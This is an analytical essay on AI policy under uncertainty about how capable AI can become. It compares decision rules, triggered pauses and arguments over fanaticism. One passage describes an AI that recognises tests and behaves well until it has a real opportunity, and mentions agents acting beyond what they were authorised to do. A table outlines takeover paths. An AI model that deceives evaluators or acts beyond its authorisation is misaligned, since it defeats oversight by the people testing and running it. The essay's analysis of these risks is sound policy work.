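MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Someone could accept the second and third steps and still reject that figure, because in the low and middle cases people could survive a serious failure, study it and try again. MIRI is pessimistic largely because it believes developers would get only one chance with superintelligence.

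To support the fourth step, MIRI describes what it considers the least a superintelligence could do. It imagines a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed, fitting about 200 years of thinking into each week. If together they could outdo every large human organisation in nearly every field, the nation would belong in the high case, even though none of them is more intelligent than the best humans.

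Whether they could do so depends on how long they would have to wait for experiments. MIRI concedes that thinking 10,000 times as fast would not make technology advance 10,000 times as fast. Suppose a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for tests. If only the thinking speeds up, the project becomes just under 10 times as fast. But MIRI argues that fast thinkers would find ways to test less, as space probe designers do by relying on careful plans and cheap simulations. If they also cut the waiting by nine-tenths, the project would be about 99 times as fast. The fourth step therefore depends heavily on how far thought can replace tests, and Luuk simply assumes in the simulations that it cannot.

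### Whether capability leads to power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to ranking dangers by intelligence because they think power matters more. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to grant an AI power only after it has proved reliable in less important work. If a robot asked to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

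Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI does enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements resolved the question. But research could also show that the risk is high, so calling it speculative is not a reason to ignore it.

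Their reply is strongest in the low case and much of the middle case, where AI would gain most of its power with people's permission. It is weaker if an AI can recognise a test and behave well until it has a real opportunity. MIRI compares this to testing whether a politician would abuse power in office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to help them. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did things their operators had not authorised, so planners can't assume that AI will use only the access people give it.

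Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their essay. An automated army is one of the most direct ways for a small group to seize power, so their argument offers little reassurance about that danger.

The table gives a rough judgement of how serious each danger could become if nobody took special precautions against it. The defences against misuse could change the first two rows considerably.

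| Danger | Least capability needed | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A competent human hacker | Mass break-ins at weakly defended networks | Break-ins that the best human teams could not manage | Almost any system is at risk unless its defenders have equally capable AI |
| Biological attack | An expert adviser, plus skilled hands and a laboratory | Release of a known pathogen | New and worse pathogens, delayed by testing | New and worse pathogens, perhaps with much less testing |
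| Seizure of power by a small group | Ordinary soldiers and officials, plus drones and robots | Control of one country | Control of one country, and perhaps some of its rivals | Control of the world, if the group is far ahead and its AI obeys |
| Takeover by many copies | Skilled remote workers in huge numbers who cooperate | Possible, but people have many chances to stop it | Harder to stop, because each copy is better than the experts opposing it | Very hard to stop, though one system might not need the copies |
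| Takeover by one far superior system | Better than large human organisations in nearly every field | Ruled out | Unlikely while organised humans can oppose it | Possible, and probably irreversible |

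## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are disputed

A low ceiling would remove some dangers and leave others, so a plan can work well in one case and badly in another. A *decision rule* turns the possible outcomes into a choice. Four plans are enough to show how the main rules work and where they disagree:

- Fast deployment: developers release AI as quickly as they can and spend heavily on defences against misuse and accidents.
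- A long halt: governments stop frontier training for a decade or more.
- A triggered pause: developers build the same defences, and governments prepare a pause that begins only when a *trigger* occurs, meaning an observable condition, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated action.
- A race: one state or company tries to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The table gives each plan a score in each case, from 0 for a permanent catastrophe to 100 for the best possible outcome. The scores are illustrative rather than measured, and a planner who disagrees with them can substitute others and recalculate the expected values. These assume a 30% chance of the low case, 50% of the middle case and 20% of the high case.

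| Plan | Low case | Middle case | High case | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast deployment with defences | 90 | 60 | 10 | 59 | 10 | 50 |
| Long halt | 50 | 60 | 60 | 57 | 50 | 40 |
| Defences plus a triggered pause | 80 | 70 | 45 | 68 | 45 | 15 |
| Race for a decisive lead | 40 | 35 | 20 | 33.5 | 20 | 50 |

Fast deployment does best in the low case, where people get the benefits early and the defences can cope, and worst in the high case, where a single failure could be permanent. The halt gives up a lot if the ceiling is low. It scores only 60 in the high case because it delays the largest benefits and some states might cheat. The triggered pause loses a little in the low case, where governments prepare for a pause that never comes, and it may start late in the high case. The race scores badly throughout. If the ceiling is low, the leader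 spends heavily on a lead that can't become decisive, and if it is high, the winner may abuse its AI or lose control of it.

### Expected value, maximin and regret

To find a plan's *expected value*, we multiply its score in each case by the probability of that case and add the results. For the triggered pause, that gives 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 45 = 68, the highest of the four plans.

The choice of plan depends on the probabilities, but it stays the same across a wide range of them. If we keep the low and middle cases in the ratio 3:5, the halt overtakes the triggered pause only when the probability of the high case passes about 54%. If we keep the middle and high cases in the ratio 5:2, fast deployment overtakes the triggered pause only when the probability of the low case passes about 63%. Two planners who put the probability of the high case at 10% and 50% could therefore still choose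 the same plan.

Expected value also requires a scale on which a 10-point gain is worth the same anywhere on it. Some people would object that extinction also prevents all future generations, and would replace the 10 for fast deployment with an enormous negative number. Even a very small chance of the high case could then determine the choice of strategy, which is itself a problem.

The *maximin* rule is to ignore the probabilities and choose the plan whose worst score is highest. The mathematician Abraham Wald studied it in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) under the name "minimax", because statisticians usually count losses instead of gains. In the table, that plan is the halt, whose worst score is 50. Oddly, it gets that score in the low case, where its main fault is wasted opportunity.

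Maximin compares only the worst scores, so a small difference there can outweigh large differences elsewhere. It chooses the halt because the halt's worst score is 5 points higher than the triggered pause's, even though the triggered pause scores 30 points more in the low case and 10 more in the middle case. If the triggered pause scored 51 instead of 45 in the high case, maximin would choose it. At 45, maximin would choose the halt even if the high case had only a one-in-a-million chance.

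*Minimax regret* is a compromise that favors the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given case is the gap between its score and the best score any plan gets in that case. The best scores here are 90, 70 and 60, so the triggered pause has regrets of 10, 0 and 15. Its largest regret, 15, is much smaller than any other plan's, so the triggered pause is the minimax regret choice. This rule may suit an official who will later have to answer to people who know how intelligent AI could become.

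Economists usually trace the rule to Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. One flaw is that adding a bad plan to the list can change the rule's choice among the others. Suppose somebody proposes a permanent worldwide ban that scores 10, 20 and 100. Its expected value is 33, the lowest on the list. But the ban raises the best score in the high case to 100, which gives the triggered pause a regret of 55 there. The halt's largest regret is still 40, so minimax regret now chooses the halt, even though nobody wants the ban. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, came to regard minimax rules as "ill-founded".

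None of these rules selects the race, because the halt and the triggered pause both score higher in every case. Changing the probabilities can't make the race the best option, so someone who favours it has to dispute the scores, perhaps by arguing that a hostile state would win if everyone else stopped.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Planners can also start with a plan and search systematically for conditions that would make it fail, a method called robust decision making. According to Lempert and Popper, it emerged at the research organisation RAND in the early 1990s, when they were working on climate change and on eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was trying to work out how imperfect computer models could still inform decisions. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask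 which actions today will serve our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Planners propose some plans and agree on what would count as failure.
2. A computer works out how each plan performs in a large number of plausible futures, including ones that few people expect.
3. The planners look for what the failures have in common.
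4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes the method as using computation to make better decisions rather than better predictions. In slides on the method, Lempert (2015) recommends using the computer to help people discuss a problem, "not to dictate conclusions". People who will never agree on the probability of every future may still agree that a particular weakness is worth fixing.

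The method often favours plans that change as events unfold. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that countries cut emissions but limits how expensive the cuts can get. The triggered pause is a plan of this kind, because it imposes the burden of a halt only if there is a sign that one is needed.

The plan's obvious weakness is its trigger. The tests might miss a dangerous ability, or officials might see the warning and argue about what it means. AI could also improve so quickly that the pause begins too late, or a rival state could refuse to join. Suppose one of these failures reduces the plan's score in the high case from 45 to 20. Its expected value falls to 63, still the highest in the table, but its largest regret rises to 40, the same as the halt's, so it is no longer the best choice under minimax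 regret. The halt also has the higher expected value once the probability of the high case exceeds about 30%, instead of 54%. If the trigger has an even chance of working, that threshold is about 39%.

The trigger could also go off needlessly. If that happened in the low case and started a pause as long as the halt, the plan's score there might fall from 80 to 50. Its expected value would then be 59, no better than fast deployment, and its largest regret would again be 40. A pause that governments could end quickly would do less damage, which is a reason to also plan in advance how to end it.

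A government choosing between the halt and the triggered pause therefore has to consider both how high the ceiling is and whether anyone would obey the trigger. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that false alarms destroy a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. It also cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much was enough, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. A vague trigger could similarly undermine cooperation among states deciding whether to pause.

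Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what would make them act and what they would do. They might also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. That could make a company's promise more believable, but it would do little to stop a powerful state from breaking its own.

### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

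Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing AI policy on expected values. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as motor insurers do, but AI has never caused human extinction. The second is to use a model, as scientists do when they use physics to estimate the danger from asteroids, but nobody has a reliable model of technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a guess.

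Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. The participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Track records don't help much, because they show little about how well someone judges rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk and still have an excellent record.

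Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are also unstable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that between two surveys a year apart, the median expert date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The later survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may reflect the time employers need to adopt the machines, but Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

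These numbers concern extinction and timing, not how intelligent AI can become, but the 30%, 50% and 20% in the table are no better supported.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute: a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that standard, a forecaster's hunch is a poor reason to forbid a company to build something. They want policies that people with very different values can accept and that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

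The usual reply is that a government still has to do something, and whatever it does implies some view of the probabilities. We can work out what view each choice in the table implies. The halt has a higher expected value than the triggered pause only if:

15*H* > 30*L* + 10*M*

Here *L*, *M* and *H* are the probabilities of the low, middle and high cases. Even if the low case is impossible, *H* has to be more than 40%. A government that accepts these scores and chooses the halt is therefore acting as if the high case had a more than 40% chance. By the same reasoning, a government that prefers fast deployment to the triggered pause is acting as if the low case were more likely than not.

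A government could avoid this by choosing a plan that no set of probabilities supports, such as the race. But a standard result in decision theory shows that, in a table like this one, some other plan, or a random choice between other plans, would do better in every case. Savage thought that careful study of which plans survive this kind of comparison leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities.

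Narayanan and Kapoor rely on probabilities too when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. They also ask for policies that do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. This test is sensible, but a robust policy must also do tolerably well if the risk is large. Fast deployment passes their test easily but scores 10 in the high case.

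The reply doesn't show that anyone's probabilities are right, though. Learning that choosing the halt implies at least a 40% chance of the high case gives a government no evidence that the chance is that high. A government might also reject the halt because it believes it has no right to impose one, and describing that as a belief about the ceiling would be misleading. The scores could include the loss of freedom, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone knows how to measure it.

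Nobody should trust a precise probability such as 20%, but the choice between plans rarely needs one. Someone choosing between the halt and a reliable triggered pause needs to judge only whether the probability of the high case is above or below about 54%, or a somewhat lower threshold if the low case seems very unlikely. People with very different estimates can often agree on which side of the threshold the probability falls. When they can't, they at least know that this is what they disagree about.

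### Scenario planning in 2026

Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend using AI forecasts to build scenarios rather than to find a single best estimate. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They need only agree that it is plausible, that it would matter, and that they aren't ready for it.

Sarma and colleagues mainly discuss when artificial general intelligence will arrive, but their reasoning also applies to the ceiling on AI's intelligence. They examine the common argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early, which is an informal version of minimax regret. They see its appeal, since a government that started preparing in the 2020s would still have useful experts and testing centres if advanced AI took until 2050. But premature regulation can protect large companies from competition, hamper the use of AI for defence,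 and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. They add that the same argument could justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

One approach is to separate measures that help in every scenario from those that make sense only in some. Governments need technical expertise and the ability to test AI models whatever happens, whereas strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if advanced AI is close. This approach also uses different assumptions for different problems. Security planners should assume the shortest plausible timeline, because an unexpected dangerous ability would do far more harm than a testing centre built too early. Policies on jobs can respond to changes in the labour market, provided governments set up support in advance.

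They have less confidence in triggers than the triggered pause requires. They suggest signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research, but they advise against tripwires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would obey a trigger, but it's also a reason to commit in advance. If passing a threshold leads only to more discussion, the plan may score closer to 20 than 45.

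*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asks what a government would need to be able to do in a wide range of crises. It gives the example of Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Although the government had predicted a pandemic, its preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they were of little use against COVID-19.

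They compiled 28 varied scenarios covering cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power, deliberately including opposites such as intended and unintended harm. For each scenario, they judged whether a particular government capability would help, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be, and what harm it might do to others. They could then apply several decision rules to the same ratings. One selects capabilities that help in many scenarios without much harm, another selects those that have no substitute, and another selects those needed in the worst scenarios.

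Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If that result holds up, governments could begin preparing before they agree on how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, which suggests that coordination rarely ends a crisis by itself, though it seems to help in almost all of them. Containing AI systems already in use met the standard in 32%, more than any other capability.

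The evidence is limited, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and no more than two people rated each one. The similarity between the rules' rankings may also be weaker evidence than it appears, because the rules share many of the same ratings. A government can use the method to decide which capabilities to have, but not when to invest in them, because the method doesn't set triggers.

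Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight to avoid relying on predictions. But as they acknowledge, a type of scenario then counts for more if more of the chosen scenarios are of that type. When US officials compiled 15 national emergency scenarios in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities also leaned toward terrorism. Most of Mengesha and colleagues' own scenarios resemble a future in which AI advances quickly.

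The table of plans shows the effect. With one scenario for each case, the triggered pause averages 65 and the halt about 57. With one low scenario, one middle scenario and four high ones, the triggered pause averages 55 and the halt about 58. The planners would have reversed their decision without anyone stating a probability.

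## Deciding how much weight a small chance of a very high ceiling deserves

Some people think the table of plans badly understates the high case, where humanity's whole future may be at stake, and that even a small chance of a very high ceiling should decide the strategy. Their reasoning, which we can call the *dominance argument*, has three steps:

1. AI in the high case could destroy humanity or give it a vastly better future, so nearly all the value at stake lies in that case.
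2. Expected value depends on both stakes and probability, so large enough stakes can outweigh a small probability.
3. Anyone who gives the high case even a small probability should therefore choose the plan that does best there, and can largely ignore the low and middle cases.

The idea behind the first step is older than the debate about AI. *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post by David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, begins with Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. The survivors of the first war could probably rebuild civilisation, whereas the second would leave no later generations.

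Suppose the stakes are 1,000 times as large in the high case as in the other two. If *p* is the probability of the high case, it outweighs the others when:

1,000*p* > 1 − *p*

This is true whenever *p* is more than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In the table of plans, with the probabilities of the low and middle cases in the ratio 3:5, the halt had a higher expected value than the triggered pause only if the probability of the high case was above about 54%. If each point in the high-case column is worth 1,000 points elsewhere, that threshold falls to about 0.12%.

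### Small chances and minute ones

People who give the high case a few per cent don't need stakes this large to prefer the triggered pause. Suppose a sceptic gives the low case a probability of 70%, the middle case 25% and the high case 5%. On the original scores, fast deployment has an expected value of 78.5 and the triggered pause 75.75. The pause overtakes fast deployment once a point in the high case is worth about 2.6 points elsewhere. The sceptic could accept that weighting because losses in the high case are much harder to reverse.

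Many people neglect a 1% risk of serious harm. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a study in which some subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Wilkinson calls this foolish, which seems right.

The triggered pause is much harder to justify if the planner considers the high case almost impossible. If the high case has a probability of one in a million and the low case is three times as likely as the middle case, a point in the high case has to be worth about 143,000 points elsewhere before the triggered pause beats fast deployment. If the probability is one in 10 quadrillion, the point has to be worth more than a quadrillion. To justify the triggered pause at such odds, the planner has to accept *fanaticism*, the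 view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize is better than a sure good.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how a tiny chance of a huge payoff can decide a choice. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him another 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do this. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The problem comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, in which he admitted that he had no satisfactory answer.

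The high case is much more like the house fire than the mugger's promise. To put its probability below one in a million, a planner would need an argument against it with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. None of the arguments about data, experiments or chaos is nearly that reliable. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend gives Pascal similar advice, telling him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

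Even a funder who gives the high case a 20% chance may doubt that any single grant has more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares causes with low odds of success to voting, which people consider sensible even though one vote rarely decides an election. If 10,000 grants each reduced the risk by one in a million, together they would reduce it by one percentage point. Funders who rejected each grant as a long shot would lose that reduction, so it makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole.

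### What each way out costs

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, which he illustrates with a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. One would certainly save a person from dying of malaria. The other would fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. A fanatic chooses the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

This is surprisingly hard to reject without giving up something else. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks worth making because it multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning by just 0.1%. After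 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must be one of three kinds. A "reckless" theory, their term for nearly the same view as fanaticism, implies that every trade in the series is worth making. A "timid" theory implies that at least one trade is not worth making, no matter how much the prize grows. The third kind allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. They leave this third kind to other philosophers and concentrate on the drawbacks of the first two.

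**Bounded value.** The most natural reason to refuse a trade is that there is a limit to how good extra years can be. This would also limit the stakes in the high case, so a sufficiently small probability of it would no longer matter. But suppose 10 billion happy years is already very close to the limit, and you can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On this view, you should choose the first toss to avoid risking the extra second.

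An even stranger consequence of limiting the total value of the world is that saving our civilisation would add almost nothing if enough civilisations had already flourished in distant galaxies to bring the universe close to the limit. A government would need to know about alien history to decide how much human extinction matters. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can get, since another year of misery seems no less bad when it follows many others. A limit only on how good things can get would give little help to a planner worried that AI could cause vast suffering.

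In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons, as Wilkinson explains it, is that we live only once and don't have time for extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this makes sense for decisions about one's own life. But the fate of the world depends on the choices of a huge number of people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed.

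The same point applies to dangers. Suppose a government ignores every risk below one in 1,000 and faces 1,000 independent risks just under that level. It then has about a 63% chance of suffering at least one of the disasters it ignored.

The result can also depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. A planner might give an AI catastrophe a 2% chance overall, then list thousands of versions that differ in the month, the company and the method of attack. If each version falls below the probability cutoff, the planner ignores all of them. Beckstead and Thomas suggest lining up the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends. With a cutoff of one in 10,000, nearly all of the 2% would still count.

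Even the repaired rule gives odd results near the cutoff. Under it, a chance just below the cutoff of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore small risks also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. They would see no reason to reduce the chance of extinction from one in 20,000 to one in a billion, even if doing so were nearly free.

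Accepting fanaticism avoids these problems, but a fanatic may not stay interested in AI for long. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on some weak assumptions, anyone who accepts fanaticism must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Such a person would fund AI safety only if it offered the best chance of infinitely many happy lives, and would drop it for any project, however strange, that offered a slightly better chance. Fanatics can also face gambles that they prefer to every possible outcome of those gambles, so whatever they won, they would want to exchange it for another turn.

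Wilkinson considers fanaticism less implausible than the alternatives, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Fanaticism is harder to defend as a basis for public policy, since whoever told the most extravagant story could dictate what the government did. A planner can check whether the dispute matters. If the same plan is still best after removing possibilities whose combined chance is below, say, one in a million, fanatics and their critics can both support it.

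### How other dangers shrink the stakes

Published estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, are often high. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions one estimate of 1 in 6 for this century. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that such a high risk usually makes preventing extinction less important, because a species that faces it every century probably has a short future to protect.

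His starting point is a simple model. Every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Now suppose we eliminate a fraction *f* of this century's risk. The chance of survival rises by *fr*, so the gain is:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20% adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5 centuries, and halving a risk of 2% adds 1 point to the chance of a future worth 50. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely can't be worth more than one century. If we compare reductions of the same number of percentage points, pessimism makes the gain smaller. Reducing the risk by 1 point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth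 of a century when it is 20%.

It is hard to claim that preventing an AI catastrophe would protect millions of years of civilisation while also expecting nuclear war and engineered pandemics to keep the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 6 every century. At that level of risk, on Thorstad's model, preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe saves an average of six centuries. That is still an enormous benefit, but it is far too small to make every other concern irrelevant.

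The main reply is that some measures might reduce risk permanently. If the risk is 1 in 6 per century, the expected future is worth 5 centuries. Halving the risk in every century raises that to 11, a gain of 6 centuries, compared with half a century from halving it in this century alone. The gain is larger still if we are living in what philosophers call a *time of perils*, a dangerous period after which the risk will fall to a very low level. If the risk fell to 1% per century after this one, halving this century's risk of 1 in 6 would be worth about 8 centuries. If it fell to 0.01%, the gain would be about 833 centuries.

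Thorstad doubts that such a fall is coming. In a summary of the paper, Harris describes his objections to three reasons for expecting one:

- Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has turned this hope into a precise and convincing argument.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. The economic model behind this idea assumes that consumption causes the danger, whereas new technology probably causes the worst of it.
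- People may settle other planets, but that would offer little protection against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

A reader of Harris's summary complained that many people believe in a time of perils mainly because of advanced AI, which Thorstad's paper discusses only in a footnote. A superintelligence that reliably protected people could perhaps prevent wars and pandemics for a very long time, which AI in the low case probably could not do. A very high ceiling might therefore restore the enormous stakes that Thorstad's model removes. But this requires believing that the AI would be extremely capable and safe, and would keep everyone else's dangerous technology under control for thousands of years. Another reader called the idea "severely unproven". Assigning the high case 1,000 times the stakes therefore relies on a forecast about the world after superintelligence, and there is even less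 evidence for that forecast than for the ceiling.

### Testing the dominance argument

The factor of 1,000 also holds only if nearly all the risk to humanity's future is in the high case. Engineered pathogens could kill nearly everyone in the middle case, and huge numbers of AI copies might take over even in the low case. Suppose the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 30% in the high case and 1% in the others. If permanent catastrophe matters most, the high case is 30 times as important as the others, and it outweighs them only if its probability is above about 3%. Many planners would give it a higher probability than that, but a factor of 30 would not justify ignoring the other cases, as a factor of 1,000 might.

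A very high ceiling also increases the possible benefits, including cures that AI at the level of human experts might never find, so larger stakes don't automatically favour caution. The halt scores 60 in the high case and the triggered pause 45, so multiplying the column by 1,000 favours the halt. But someone who shares Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build the technology first might score the halt at 40, and the same multiplication would then strongly favour the pause. Multiplying the stakes makes it more important to get the scores right but doesn't help us work out what they should be.

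Some tiny chances also have opposites that cancel them. In Hiller and Hasan (2023), *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, a stranger points out that another magical being might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so he can ignore both. Hiller and Hasan don't dismiss a chance just because it is tiny. For example, a car journey has a tiny chance of making the climate worse and an even smaller chance of making it better. These don't cancel, so the risk still counts against driving for no good reason.

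The distinction helps with a more realistic version of Pascal's mugging. In Balfour (2021), *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the minute chance that everyday actions will affect humanity's long-term future. Buying him the pint could just as easily make that future worse, and Hiller and Hasan think at least some of the risks in Balfour's story cancel in this way. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is different because we know how it could prevent harm. It could also create false confidence, but we have no reason to assume the two effects are equal.

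The chances of a huge benefit and an equally huge harm would have to be almost exactly equal for the stakes not to matter. If an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives and a 0.9-in-a-billion chance of causing a trillion deaths, it still saves 100 lives on average. A planner who wants to ignore both possibilities therefore has to show that no evidence favours either one, not just that they look roughly balanced.

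Finally, the stakes can be high in a situation that nobody can influence. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding doubts that safety work should concentrate on scenarios in which AI develops very quickly, even if more seems to be at stake in them. Permanent mistakes are also possible when AI develops slowly, and people may then have a better chance of preventing them without doing accidental harm. Anyone hoping to influence the one system that ends up in control would also have to identify it in advance, and might easily pick the wrong one. Vinding is writing about speed, but we can also ask how much influence people would have if the ceiling is very high.

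Suppose the high case has a 5% chance and stakes of 1,000, while the low and middle cases have stakes of 1. A funder can choose between a project that reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point in the low and middle cases and one that reduces it by 0.01 points in the high case. The first project is worth 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and the second is worth 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.005. A funder who followed the dominance argument would choose the second project and do about half as much good. To avoid that mistake, the funder also has to estimate *leverage*, which is how much one more unit of effort changes the outcome in each case.

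## Placing effort where risk is greatest or where it changes most

A funder deciding where to spend the next million dollars can compare the three cases by multiplying three numbers:

value of effort = probability × stakes × leverage

The risk in a case is its probability times its stakes, which are the loss we should expect in that case if nobody did anything more to prevent it. Leverage is the share of that risk that a unit of effort removes. The case with the most risk may not be the one where effort does the most good. Similarly, surgeons after a train crash don't simply start with whoever is most likely to die, because some of those people can't be saved.

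The numbers in this table are illustrative. Leverage is relative to the low case, and the comparison assumes that every case has received the same effort so far.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Stakes | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Leverage | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Risk (probability × stakes) | 0.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Value of effort (risk × leverage) | 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
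| Share of all risk | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| Best share of effort | 15% | 61% | 24% |

More than three-quarters of the risk is in the high case, but the next unit of effort does two and a half times as much good in the middle case.

Leverage might be low in the high case because the odds there are so bad. Suppose a safety programme doubles the odds of a good outcome. A 50% chance of success would rise to about 67%, but a 1% chance would rise to just under 2%, and a 99% chance to about 99.5%. The programme adds most to the chance of success when that chance is already close to even. Yudkowsky calls the S-shaped graph of this relationship the "logistic success curve". He thinks humanity is near the flat bottom of it, according to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 blog post that replies to him.

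### Splitting effort between the cases

Returns to effort usually diminish. If they didn't, the funder should spend everything on the middle case. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, explains why diminishing returns are likely when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Solving it might take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 researchers. If these seem about equally plausible, going from 10 researchers to 100 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of effort, and the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the effort so far.

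The best split makes the next unit equally valuable in every case, since otherwise the funder could do better by moving a unit from one case to another. In the example, that means:

0.3/*x*(low) = 1.25/*x*(middle) = 0.5/*x*(high)

Effort should therefore be proportional to the products, which gives shares of about 15%, 61% and 24%. The split becomes more lopsided if returns diminish more slowly. If success rose with the square root of effort, for example, the best shares would be about 5%, 82% and 13%.

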